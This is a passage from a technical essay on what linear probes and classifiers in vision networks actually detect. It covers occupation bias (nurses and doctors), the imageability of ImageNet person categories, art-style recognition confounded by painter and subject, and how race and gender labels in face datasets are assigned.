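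Ranking pictures by cosine similarity to **v** may also give a different order from ranking them by the probe's weighted sum. With **v** = (1, 0), a picture with activations (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.89. A picture with activations (4, 4) has a higher weighted sum, 4, but a lower similarity, 0.71.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) describes a way to audit models that match pictures with text by counting results instead of judging them by eye. The audit ranks face images by their similarity to the name of a healthcare job, such as "nurse", and counts a model as biased for that job if one group dominates the top of the ranking. A face image shows few signs of a job, so the ranking measures which people the model associates with nursing and gives little evidence of whether the model can recognise a nurse at work.

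### ImageNet's categories of people

The version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes has no class for CEOs, but the full collection has 2,832 categories of people. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and paid workers to confirm which ones fitted. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) examined whether pictures can represent these categories. They first set aside 1,593 offensive or potentially offensive categories, which left 1,239.

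Online workers then rated how easy it was to form a mental image of each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Each category got about nine ratings on average, and the median score was 2.60. Only 158 categories (13%) scored at least 4, the minimum Yang and colleagues recommend for categories used to train image classifiers.

Cashiers (4.20), beekeepers (4.6) and nurses passed. Demographers, epidemiologists, piano makers and movers failed. The instructions gave "professor" as an example of an in-between category, because professors may share some features but can look very different from one another.

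These ratings measure how easily people can imagine a category, not how easily they can recognise it in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although a photograph of a daughter may show nothing more specific than a girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to unfamiliar words. "Peasant" scored 3.36, while "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70. Unfamiliarity may also have lowered the score for "epidemiologist".

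The method partly determined the result for nurses. Yang and colleagues used "nurse" as one of 20 control questions, with 5 as the correct answer, and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on these questions. The score is therefore not independent evidence that nurses are easy to picture, though few people would dispute that they are.

### What a probe learns when the category fails

A classifier can often recognize categories that people find hard to picture. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to distinguish 143 categories of people, with 700 training pictures of each. On new pictures, it was right 63.8% of the time for categories that people had rated easy enough to picture and 53.0% for the rest, compared with 0.7% for guessing. The correlation between a category's rating and the network's accuracy was 0.23, so the ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

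The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5, yet the network recognised 89% of its pictures. Many of them showed ancient artefacts, some with no person present. "Conversational partner" scored 1.8, and the network recognised 20.5% of its pictures, which showed many kinds of people talking.

A category can fail the rating and still have easily recognisable pictures because of how ImageNet's creators collected them. Search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures of a category, and workers tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows it. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", whose pictures mostly show people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

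A probe trained on image search results for an occupation learns whatever those pictures have in common. Suppose 80% of the search results for "epidemiologist" show a lab coat, but only 10% of epidemiologists wear one on an ordinary day. A probe that detected lab coats would find 80% of the epidemiologists in held-out search results and 10% of those in ordinary workplace photographs. Testing on held-out search results would not expose the problem, because they come from the same source as the training pictures. The researcher would need photographs from elsewhere, with job labels taken from staff records.

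Occupations that pass can have a milder form of the same problem. Most of ImageNet's images of beekeepers also show bees, so a probe could miss a beekeeper pictured without them.

### Classifiers for doctors and nurses

Nurses have more recognisable signs than epidemiologists, but a network can still learn to use gender to identify them. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that matter most to a classifier's answer. One of its experiments used a VGG-16 trained to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from a search engine. Men made up 78% of the doctors, and women 93% of the nurses. Calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of these pictures.

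The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a test set with a more even mix of genders. The highlighted regions were often faces and hair, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

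In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) varied the mix of genders more systematically. They collected equal numbers of images of male and female doctors and nurses, balanced for skin colour, and trained AlexNet on five gender mixes. The table gives accuracy for the two extremes and the even mix.

| Training pictures | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | All four groups | Only the groups seen in training |
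|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors, female nurses | 81.0% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 79.3% |
| Equal numbers of each | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Female doctors, male nurses | 66.7% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 53.5% | 73.0% | 86.0% |

The two networks trained on the extreme mixes still classified most people in the unfamiliar groups correctly, so they had learned signs of both job and gender. They were more accurate than the balanced network on the groups they had seen in training. Someone who tested only on pictures with the same pattern as the training set would therefore prefer the networks that relied more on gender.

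These networks learned the occupations directly, but a probe trained on the same pictures could use the same correlations. Tong and Kagal call each TCAV concept "a bag of concepts", and they could not balance their own pictures for features such as posture and background.

### Workers of unclear gender

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that take a picture and a question and generate text. The pictures hid the workers' gender but left the signs of the job visible. The results may not apply to plain image classifiers such as ResNet-50.

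The researchers used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with the worker's face missing or obscured. A person checked every picture and removed those with visible signs of gender.

The researchers tracked gender through the layers by converting the activations for each patch of a picture into the form that the model uses for words. For each patch, they then found the 20 most similar words in a balanced list of male and female words, such as "husband" and "mother". They counted each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and averaged these values to score the patch. A patch with 14 female and 6 male words would score (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. To score the whole picture, they averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

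Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The researchers then asked them to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table gives the range of answers across the four models and the general pattern of the internal scores, which the researchers measured on 25 pictures per occupation.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" answers | Internal gender score |
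|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | Male throughout |
| Cleaner | 86% | 2% | Male throughout |
| Florist | 66% | 12–18% | Female in the middle layers, then a sharp fall |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3–12% | Female in the middle layers, then a sharp fall |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 27–60% | Female in the middle layers, then a sharp fall |
| Nurse | 87% | 42–67% | Female throughout, highest in the later middle layers |
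| Make-up artist | 98% | 60–88% | Female throughout, highest in the later middle layers |

For florists and hairdressers, the models' answers were mostly "male" even though the middle-layer scores indicated "female". Preschool teachers showed the same mismatch only when the four models' answers were pooled, because two of the models answered "female" for most of the pictures. For nurses, the pooled answers and the internal scores agreed.

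Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late fall as suppression of a female signal before the model answers, but the fall alone is weak evidence for this. These models compute their answer at the end of the text, so the final-layer activations of the picture's patches cannot affect it, as in the vision transformer that Huang and Chang tested. A fall in the layers just before could matter, but by then the model may already have passed the gender information to the text.

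The evidence that the middle layers matter is better. In one model, the researchers removed a gender direction from the patches' activations at layer 16, and "female" answers for nurses fell from 13 of 20 pictures to 6. They also added a female direction in the middle layers for three occupations where the model mostly answered "male". With a large enough addition, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The model clearly uses this information when asked to guess a person's gender, but the experiment did not test whether it also uses gender to recognise a nurse.

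The internal score also depends on more than the job. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score. When the researchers repeated the test with real photographs, they had only ten for "nurse", and some showed doctors, because both wear scrubs. Any result would therefore be about people in scrubs rather than nurses specifically. The scores followed a similar pattern across the layers, but the correlation of 0.64 was not statistically significant.

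### A test for "nurse"

Suppose a researcher has trained a "nurse" probe on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using search results for nurses as positives and random pictures of people as negatives. To find out what the probe detects, they can apply it, without retraining, to pairs of picture sets that differ in one respect. The job labels should come from staff records, because someone labeling the pictures by eye would use the same visual cues as the probe.

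| Sets to compare | Kept the same | If the first set scores higher | If the scores are about equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male nurses | Scrubs, hospital ward | The probe responds to gender or something that goes with it, such as hair | Gender matters little when the other signs are present |
| Nurses in scrubs and in their own clothes | People, hospital ward | It responds to the uniform | The ward or the person is enough |
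| Nurses on a ward and outdoors | People, scrubs | It responds to the hospital | The uniform or the person is enough |
| Nurses and doctors | Scrubs, ward, mix of genders | It responds to some other sign of nursing, such as a badge or a task | It detects medical staff in general |
| Nurses and people with other jobs | Own clothes, at home, mix of genders | The sets differ in something else, such as age or the camera | No sign of the job is left to detect |

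The researcher can check how the pictures were collected by comparing photos of nurses at home with photos of other people at home. Being a nurse isn't visible in itself, so a probe that still picked out the nurses would probably be responding to a difference in how the researcher collected the sets.

The probe's scores are more informative than its yes-or-no answers. Suppose its weighted sum starts at −1.5 and rises by 2.0 for scrubs, 1.0 for a hospital ward, 0.8 for a woman and 0.1 for actually being a nurse:

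| Person in the picture | Weighted sum | Probability of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse in scrubs on a ward | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Female doctor in scrubs on a ward | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Male nurse in scrubs on a ward | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Female visitor in her own clothes on a ward | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Male visitor in his own clothes on a ward | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Female nurse in her own clothes at home | −0.6 | 0.35 |

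This probe would correctly label both nurses on the ward, so testing it only on nurses in uniform would not reveal that it responds to gender. Testing it on the visitors would, because it labels the woman a nurse but not the man. In a real network, the effects may not simply add together. For example, gender might matter only when nobody is in uniform. To find such cases, the researcher needs pictures of all 16 combinations of job, uniform, setting and gender.

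With 25 pictures of each combination, there would be 50 pictures of nurses and 50 of other people in scrubs on a ward. A probe that could not distinguish the two groups would have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of such tests. Narrowing this range to between 0.47 and 0.53 would take about 700 pictures of each group.

If the probe can't distinguish nurses from doctors, the layer may still contain the information, because the probe hardly needed that difference to classify its original training pictures. The researcher can train a new probe on nurses and doctors matched for gender, setting and clothing, including scrub colour. If the new probe also works on staff from a hospital that wasn't in the training set, that would mean the layer encodes some sign that separates the two jobs. If it works only at the original hospitals, it may have learned a local sign, such as the colour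 of the nurses' badges.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include "nurse", so the researcher could use the class "stethoscope" to test whether ResNet-50 uses what the nurse probe detects. Moving the activations along the probe's vector might raise the "stethoscope" score because of the scrubs, the ward or the women in the probe's training pictures. Fitting a separate vector for each of these, on pictures matched for the other two, would help to show which one raises the score.

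## Art movements and painters' styles

Most paintings don't show their painter, whereas a photograph of a nurse shows the nurse. This makes it easy to confuse three kinds of label for paintings. "Realist painting" describes a picture. "Realist painter" describes a person, as it did in d'Aquin's test on biographies, but people often apply it to everything that person made. "A Picasso" identifies who made a picture but not its style. Labelling pictures by their painter's movement would put all of Picasso's work under Cubism, including what he painted before Cubism existed.

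The labels for movements and painters also overlap. If eight painters painted all the Realist pictures in a probe dataset, a probe can identify those pictures by recognising the eight painters.

### Networks trained on 20 styles

In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise painting styles and then examined the networks' activations. The pictures came from WikiArt, an online collection that had 81,449 paintings by 1,119 artists when they downloaded it in 2015. They merged some of its 27 styles and dropped Symbolism, which contained many mislabelled pictures. This left 76,921 paintings in 20 styles, ranging from 934 in Fauvism to 13,060 in Impressionism. They trained on 85% of the paintings and kept 5.5%, or about 4,200, for the final test.

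The researchers adapted AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet by replacing the output for 1,000 ImageNet classes with one for 20 styles. They trained some networks on paintings alone and started others from ImageNet weights. They also made versions with two additional layers before the output, of 1,024 and 512 activations. A wide layer can separate 20 styles without placing similar paintings from different styles near each other. The researchers expected narrower layers to bring such paintings closer together and make the activations easier to analyse.

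| Network | Accuracy, paintings only | Accuracy, starting from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | not reported | 58.2% |
| AlexNet with narrow layers | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| VGGNet | 51.6% | 60.1% |
| VGGNet with narrow layers | 55.2% | 62.8% |
| ResNet | 45.0% (50 layers) | 63.7% (152 layers) |
| ResNet with narrow layers | 48.0% (50 layers) | 60.2% (152 layers) |

Always answering "Impressionism" would be correct for about 17% of the paintings, so all the networks learned a good deal. The narrow layers lowered the best ResNet's accuracy by 3.5 points, although Elgammal and colleagues write that these layers did not reduce accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the accuracy of AlexNet and VGGNet by about 8 to 11 points, so filters learned from photographs of objects evidently help to recognise styles.

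### A handful of components

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, as Glocker and colleagues did with chest X-rays, to the 512 activations of the last narrow layer. Write **u**_j for the direction with the j-th largest variation and **m** for the average activations. A painting's position on component j is

**u**_j · (**a** − **m**).

If λ_j is the variance of these positions, the first r components hold a share of the total variance equal to

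(λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ₅₁₂).

With only three components and variances of 6, 3 and 1, for example, the first two would hold 90%.

This analysis mainly used 1,485 paintings by 60 artists from another website, Artchive. Depending on the network, 6 to 10 components accounted for 95% of the variance, and the first two accounted for 60% to 74%. On 62,000 WikiArt paintings, three of the networks needed 7 to 10 components to reach 95%. Elgammal and colleagues conclude that art history intrinsically has a small number of underlying factors.

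The researchers' measurements suggest that the narrow layers are a large part of the reason. Before these layers were added, the same 1,485 paintings needed between 36 and 491 components. The training task also favours a small number of components. The probabilities for 20 styles depend only on the differences between 20 scores, so at most 19 independent directions in the last layer can affect the answer. Training does little to preserve variation along any others.

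### Dates and Wölfflin's contrasts

The paintings formed a rough circle when plotted on the first two components. It ran from the Renaissance through Baroque, Impressionism and Cubism to abstract and Pop art, which lay near the Renaissance. In the ResNet with narrow layers, a painting's position around the circle had a correlation of 0.77 with its date, although the network had never received dates.

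Much of this correlation follows from the style labels, because a network that separates Renaissance paintings from Pop art also separates pictures made more than 400 years apart. The tendency of successive styles to be neighbours is more interesting, because the labels don't give their order. One could test whether the network encodes date as well as style by checking whether early and late Impressionist paintings occupy different positions.

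Elgammal and colleagues also compared the components with five contrasts that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin (1864–1945) used to describe the change from Renaissance to Baroque painting. The definitions below follow *AI Art Neural Constellation* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which later studied the same contrasts.

| Contrast | Renaissance side | Baroque side |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or painterly | Clear outlines around separate objects | Blurred outlines and swift brushstrokes |
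| Planar or recessional | Objects in layers parallel to the canvas | Objects at an angle, with an emphasis on depth |
| Closed or open | Figures balanced within the frame | Figures cut off, with a sense of space beyond the frame |
| Multiplicity or unity | Distinct, independent parts | Parts that merge into a whole |
| Absolute or relative clarity | Forms that are easy to make out | Forms subordinate to the overall visual effect |

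Art historians rated 1,000 of the Artchive paintings from 1 to 5 on each of Wölfflin's contrasts. In every network, the first component correlated most strongly with the ratings for planar versus recessional (0.37 to 0.53), and the second with those for linear versus painterly (0.26 to 0.48). Elgammal and colleagues describe the components as aligned with these two contrasts and say their results verify Wölfflin's theory quantitatively.

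### How close the alignment is

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. The highest correlation, 0.53, corresponds to about 28%. If the planar or recessional ratings had a standard deviation of one point, predicting them from the first component would still leave a typical error of about 0.85 points. The lowest correlation for linear or painterly, 0.26, corresponds to 7%.

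The first component may simply reflect how abstract a painting is. Elgammal and colleagues note that it separates figurative art from abstract art and art with distorted figures. An abstract painting may have no objects that could recede into depth, so a component for "abstract" would also correlate with "planar". Repeating the calculation on figurative paintings alone would help show whether the component reflects depth or abstraction.

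The researchers had also trained these networks on style labels, including several for the Renaissance and one for Baroque, and Wölfflin chose his contrasts because they distinguish those periods. If two equally common styles had average ratings of 2 and 4 on some contrast, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, a component that encoded only a painting's style would have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. The network could therefore reach 0.53 without representing depth or outlines separately from style. Correlations among paintings of the same style would be much better evidence that it represents them separately.

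In every network, one of the first five components had almost no correlation with any of the contrasts. In a non-linear map of AlexNet's activations, the dimension that separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism was also unrelated to the contrasts. Elgammal and colleagues see this as a limitation of Wölfflin's concepts. It equally limits the claim that the networks' representations align with those concepts, since these networks separate some styles by features that the contrasts don't describe.

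### Later tests of the contrasts

Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings of 6,000 WikiArt paintings and 3,200 pictures from eight image generators. They taught people each contrast and averaged five ratings per picture. They say they reconfirmed the earlier finding, but for human art, the highest correlation for each contrast among 30 components in their ResNet-50 was only 0.19 to 0.33, or about 4% to 11% of the variance. The planar or recessional contrast, which had the highest correlations in the earlier study, had the lowest here. This may be partly because people who have just learned the contrasts probably give noisier ratings than art historians, and noise lowers correlations.

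The highest correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.15 for the generated pictures and between 0.17 and 0.34 for human art. Khan and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to a narrower range of styles, and the ratings of generated pictures did vary less. But with only 400 pictures per generator, the best of 30 unrelated components would reach about 0.12 by chance, so the components may be unrelated to the contrasts in these pictures.

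They also added two narrow layers to their convolutional networks, as Elgammal and colleagues had done. This lowered the correlation with date in every case.

CLIP makes it possible to test the contrasts in a network that nobody trained specifically on style labels. Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025), in *WP-CLIP*, first tried the ordinary network. They measured a picture's similarity to the word for each side of a contrast, such as "linear" (s₁) and "painterly" (s₂), and computed the score

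s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

The rank correlation of these scores with human ratings was between −0.06 and 0.06 for all five contrasts. CLIP's image and text parts were then fine-tuned on 1,000 rated paintings, and the model was tested on 800 generated pictures. The correlation rose to 0.57 for linear or painterly and 0.54 for clarity, but only to between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other three.

Ghildyal and colleagues conclude that ordinary CLIP does not capture Wölfflin's contrasts. Their test supports only the narrower claim that CLIP does not connect pictures with his technical use of words. CLIP's image activations could distinguish blurred outlines from sharp ones even if its text encoder did not associate "painterly" with either. Fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because it changes the activations. The appropriate test would be a linear probe trained on the same 1,000 ratings with CLIP's weights fixed.

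### The "Realism" class

The second-largest class in the study by Elgammal and colleagues is "Realism", with 11,528 paintings, or 15% of the total. It combines three WikiArt styles that Khan and colleagues also merged: Realism, Contemporary Realism and New Realism. The Realist movement began in France in the mid-nineteenth century, while Contemporary Realism dates from the later twentieth. Painters in both depict recognisable things in a fairly lifelike way, but so do many Baroque painters. A network could therefore do well on this class without having learned to recognise the nineteenth-century movement. Elgammal and colleagues give no separate totals or accuracies for the three styles.

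The merger also changes what counts as an error. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (2024) tested CLIP on matching WikiArt paintings with style names, and CLIP was right for 24.6% of them. Its most unexpected mistake was choosing Contemporary Realism for Impressionist, Romantic, Realist and Baroque paintings. With the merged class, that choice would be correct for the Realist paintings.

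The art historians who worked on *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) noted that WikiArt's Romantic and Realist pictures also overlap. Six of them named the style of 50 paintings, ten from each of five styles. Their agreement with WikiArt averaged 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With five equally common labels, chance agreement is 20%, so on average a historian agreed with WikiArt on about 64% of the paintings (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55). The historians also agreed only moderately with one another.

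Elgammal and colleagues themselves call WikiArt's labels noisy. *Formal Analysis of Art* (2022) adds that giving each painting a single style is artificial, because styles overlap and blend. An art historian might well have agreed with the best ResNet on some of the paintings counted as its errors.

### Recognising the painter instead of the style

Even with perfect labels, a network could learn which movement each painter belongs to and classify pictures by recognising the painter. Suppose a probe that encodes nothing about style must choose among four equally common movements, but recognises the painter of 60% of the test pictures. It would get those right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, for an accuracy of 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25).

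Painters are easy to recognise from a network's activations. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) describes a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP that picked the right artist, out of 372 from WikiArt, for 72.8% of held-out pictures. If each artist had worked in a single style, looking up the predicted artist's style would have given the right style for at least 72.8% of the pictures.

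The remedy is to keep all of a painter's work on the same side of the split, as Glocker and colleagues did with each patient's X-rays. Elgammal and colleagues do not report doing this. WikiArt has about 73 paintings per artist, so in a random split nearly every painter in the test set would also appear in the training set. Elgammal and colleagues found that certain painters lay at the extremes of their styles, and that Henri Rousseau's work dominated a separate group. They take this to confirm these painters' importance, but a network that had learned to recognise individual painters could produce the same pattern.

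Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, measures how much the split matters for networks not fine-tuned on art. The dataset has four movements, eight painters per movement and ten works per painter. To classify a painting, Ashton finds the five others with the most similar activations and takes their most common movement. The stricter version excludes the painter's other works from the search. The table's last column shows how often the same method identifies the painter when those works are included.

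| Movement | CLIP, all works available | CLIP, without the painter's other works | ResNet-50, without the painter's other works | Painter identified from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 40.0% |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 23.8% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% | 53.8% | 71.3% |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Overall, CLIP's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 76.6%. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, which has no classes for art movements, yet it averaged 65% under the stricter rule, compared with 25% for guessing. Its penultimate layer therefore contains information that helps distinguish these movements even for unfamiliar painters. The experiment doesn't show whether this is also true of Realism, which was not among the four movements.

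The decline was largest for Surrealism, and two painters account for much of it. When their other works were unavailable, CLIP placed only 10% of Joan Miró's paintings and 20% of André Masson's in the right movement, compared with 50% to 80% for the other six Surrealists. Arshile Gorky, an Abstract Expressionist, is the clearest case of a painter whom CLIP recognises but usually fails to place in the right movement. It identified him 90% of the time, but placed only 20% of his paintings correctly by movement when his other works were unavailable.

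Ashton attributes the uneven decline in accuracy to how recognisable the painters are. The two movements with the more recognisable painters did lose the most accuracy, but there are only four movements, and across the 32 painters, recognisability had almost no correlation (0.06) with accuracy under the stricter rule. Part of the decline may come from having fewer correct neighbours available. Under the stricter rule, a painting has 70 possible neighbours from its own movement instead of 79, but still 80 from each of the others. Removing nine works by other painters of the same movement instead would show how much this matters.

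### Recognising the subject instead of the style

Even with a split by painter, a probe can rely on what the paintings depict. Ashton acknowledges that Impressionist landscapes and Cubist still lifes differ in subject as well as style. Such differences might partly explain why Surrealism lost 20 points and Impressionism four, though Ashton argues that they can't. If one Impressionist's landscapes are unavailable, another's can serve as neighbours, but a Surrealist's invented objects may have no close match in anyone else's work.

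Elgammal and colleagues claim that their networks don't rely on subject matter at all. Their evidence is that Renaissance art, with its many religious subjects, lies next to modern art on the circle. But this only shows that subject doesn't separate the two periods on the first two components, and other components could still reflect it. The claim also fits poorly with their description of the first component as figurative versus abstract, which is partly a difference in whether a painting depicts anything.

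Matching paintings with the names of styles has the same problem. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, tested nine versions of CLIP on works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The best version ranked the right style first for 45.7% of them. It mislabelled one Realist work as Rococo. In a three-dimensional plot of the activations, the correctly and incorrectly classified paintings were thoroughly mixed. Asperti and colleagues take this as a sign that features other than style dominate, but caution that the reduction to three dimensions could also explain it. The two groups could also be mixed if the activations were arranged entirely by style, because every style could include both correctly and incorrectly classified paintings.

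Limpijankit and colleagues found more direct evidence that text-generating models like those Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested rely on a painting's subject when naming its style. They cut each painting into 16 patches and decomposed the models' activations for the patches into 128 recurring patterns, which art historians inspected. One pattern consisted of trees and forests, and the model they were examining associated it with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. The historians judged 22 of 75 patterns that the model linked to its answers irrelevant to the style it had named.

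To test whether the models use these patterns, the researchers blurred the four patches in each painting most strongly associated with its style. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than blurring four random patches did, so the models depend on what is in those patches. But blurring a patch of forest removes both the brushwork and the trees, so the test doesn't show whether the models depend on one or both.

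Ashton proposes matching subjects across movements in future work. For Realism, a researcher could train a probe on landscapes by some Realists and Impressionists, then test it on landscapes by other painters from the same two movements. The probe could not succeed by recognising familiar painters or by distinguishing landscapes from other subjects, although Realists and Impressionists might still have painted different kinds of landscape.

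## Errors that come from the labels and the example images

Matching paintings by subject, or nurses by uniform, helps only if the labels are right. Labels for people are often guesses that a person or a program made from a photograph.

### How faces get their labels

UTKFace, the dataset behind d'Aquin's age estimator, has more than 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116. According to AICIP, the group that distributes it, the DEX algorithm estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a human annotator checked the estimates. The file names record gender as 0 (male) or 1 (female) and race as 0 (White), 1 (Black), 2 (Asian), 3 (Indian) or 4 (Others). If d'Aquin kept these codes, the groups that stood out in his network's last layer were women and Asian people. Ethnicity 4, which scored higher after the first group of residual blocks, would be "Others". This label covers several groups, including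 Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so a high score for it is hard to interpret.

Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool describe DEX in *IMDB-WIKI* as an estimator of apparent age, built from VGG-16 networks first trained on ImageNet. D'Aquin's network also started from ImageNet weights, and he trained and tested it on ages that DEX had estimated and an annotator had checked. If DEX overestimated bald men's ages and the annotator didn't correct this, d'Aquin's network could learn the same mistake without raising its measured error. Its average error of 6.44 years is measured against the checked estimates, so its average error against people's real ages could be larger.

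For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, and had three workers label each one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They accepted a label if at least two workers chose it. If all three disagreed, they gave the picture to three more workers, and discarded it if those workers didn't agree either. They then trained a model on the accepted labels, applied it to the same pictures and rechecked by hand those where its prediction differed from the label. This recheck can't catch a wrong label that the model also predicts.

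The voting rule affects race and gender labels differently. With seven race labels, three workers can give three different answers, so some of the most ambiguous faces drop out. The remaining faces are easier for people to classify, and probably for probes too. With two gender labels, at least two of three workers always agree, so an ambiguous face stays in the dataset with the majority label. If 60% of all workers would call a face female, a majority of three randomly chosen workers will label it male 35% of the time.

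Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census race categories and dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, but acknowledged that others often treat it as an ethnicity. Krug and colleagues had trouble telling FairFace's Latino faces from a random group. This may be due more to the label than to VGG16.

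How researchers find example images can also cause errors. Kärkkäinen and Joo note that some datasets, including UTKFace, were collected by searching the web for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return mainly stereotypical faces or celebrities. They built FairFace by detecting faces in a large collection of Flickr pictures, without searching for any group by name.

### The same race labels in four datasets

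Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether race labels mean the same thing in different datasets. They took four datasets that all use some version of the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian, trained a ResNet-50 on each to predict the labels, and tested each network on the other datasets. They treated each network as an approximation of the rules that its dataset's annotators had followed.

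| Training dataset | People in it | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The labels clearly have a good deal in common, but accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets. A race probe may lose this much accuracy on a second dataset because the annotators divided the racial categories differently, not necessarily because it memorised its training pictures.

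Another explanation is that the datasets contain different faces. BFW shows only 800 people, so the other datasets will contain many kinds of face that a network trained on BFW has not seen. To test which explanation was right, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a network on each third. Networks trained on thirds of one dataset generally agreed with one another more than networks trained on four whole datasets did, although they had seen fewer faces. They conclude that the annotators' rules conflict, because a shortage of faces would have reduced agreement more among the networks with smaller training sets. But the three thirds come from the same source, so they lack the same kinds of face, and networks trained on them may make the same mistakes on those faces. A better test would be to have the annotators of one dataset label the faces of another.

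Agreement also varied between labels. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. Its average over the four datasets was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu then collected 27 to 49 photographs of each of eight ethnic groups. Agreement between the networks was almost perfect for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much lower for Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Balochi of western South Asia (0.35).

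Khan and Fu think the datasets encode stereotypes. They think high agreement on "Black" may mean only that the datasets show a narrow range of Black people. The samples are small, but the difference between Icelanders and Sardinians is too large for a few odd photographs to explain. So a probe for "White" could do very well on one dataset's test pictures but be unreliable for Sardinians, and this would not show up in a single accuracy figure.

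### Perceived and self-reported categories

Khan and Fu also point out that other fields often use self-reported race, whereas annotators of face datasets assign it from appearance. This affects what a probe's accuracy means. Suppose perceived and self-reported gender differ for 5% of the people in a dataset. A probe that matched self-reported gender perfectly would score 95% against the annotators' labels. A probe that relied on the same haircuts and clothes as the annotators could score 100% while contradicting the self-reports of 5% of the people.

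Keyes (2018) raises a more basic objection to such labels in *The Misgendering Machines*. Keyes examined whether 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, assumed that gender is binary, unchangeable and physiological. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers that focused on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physiological.

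Keyes argues that all three assumptions are false and that systems built on them leave out transgender people. A dataset that codes gender as 0 or 1 cannot record a non-binary person's gender, and it may record a trans woman as male. Keyes also cites research finding that people judge gender in daily life by posture, dress and voice, then justify the judgment by pointing to the body. If annotators do the same, a probe trained on their labels also learns about dress and posture, even if its name suggests that it detects anatomy.

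The problem extends beyond research papers. In *How we Teach Computer Vision to See Race and Gender*, Scheuerman (2022) reports that commercial systems for analysing faces and labelling images treat gender as binary. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined the image databases, reasoning that the available data determines what such systems can do.

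Labels for perceived gender are appropriate for some kinds of audit. Khan and Fu, summarising an argument by Hanna and colleagues, note that people are affected by the race others believe them to be, and the same presumably holds for gender. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a program that screens job applicants by video treats people who look like women differently. Labels based on self-reported gender would put a trans man whom everyone takes for a woman in the wrong group for that purpose.

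The reply doesn't apply to an audit of whether the program works for trans people, because the perceived labels don't identify them. It also doesn't specify whose perception matters. Khan and Fu cite evidence that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, so Mechanical Turk workers may not see the applicants as an employer in another country would. An auditor who uses perceived labels should at least say who assigned them, and could report how often the annotators disagreed.

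### Gender signals outside the person

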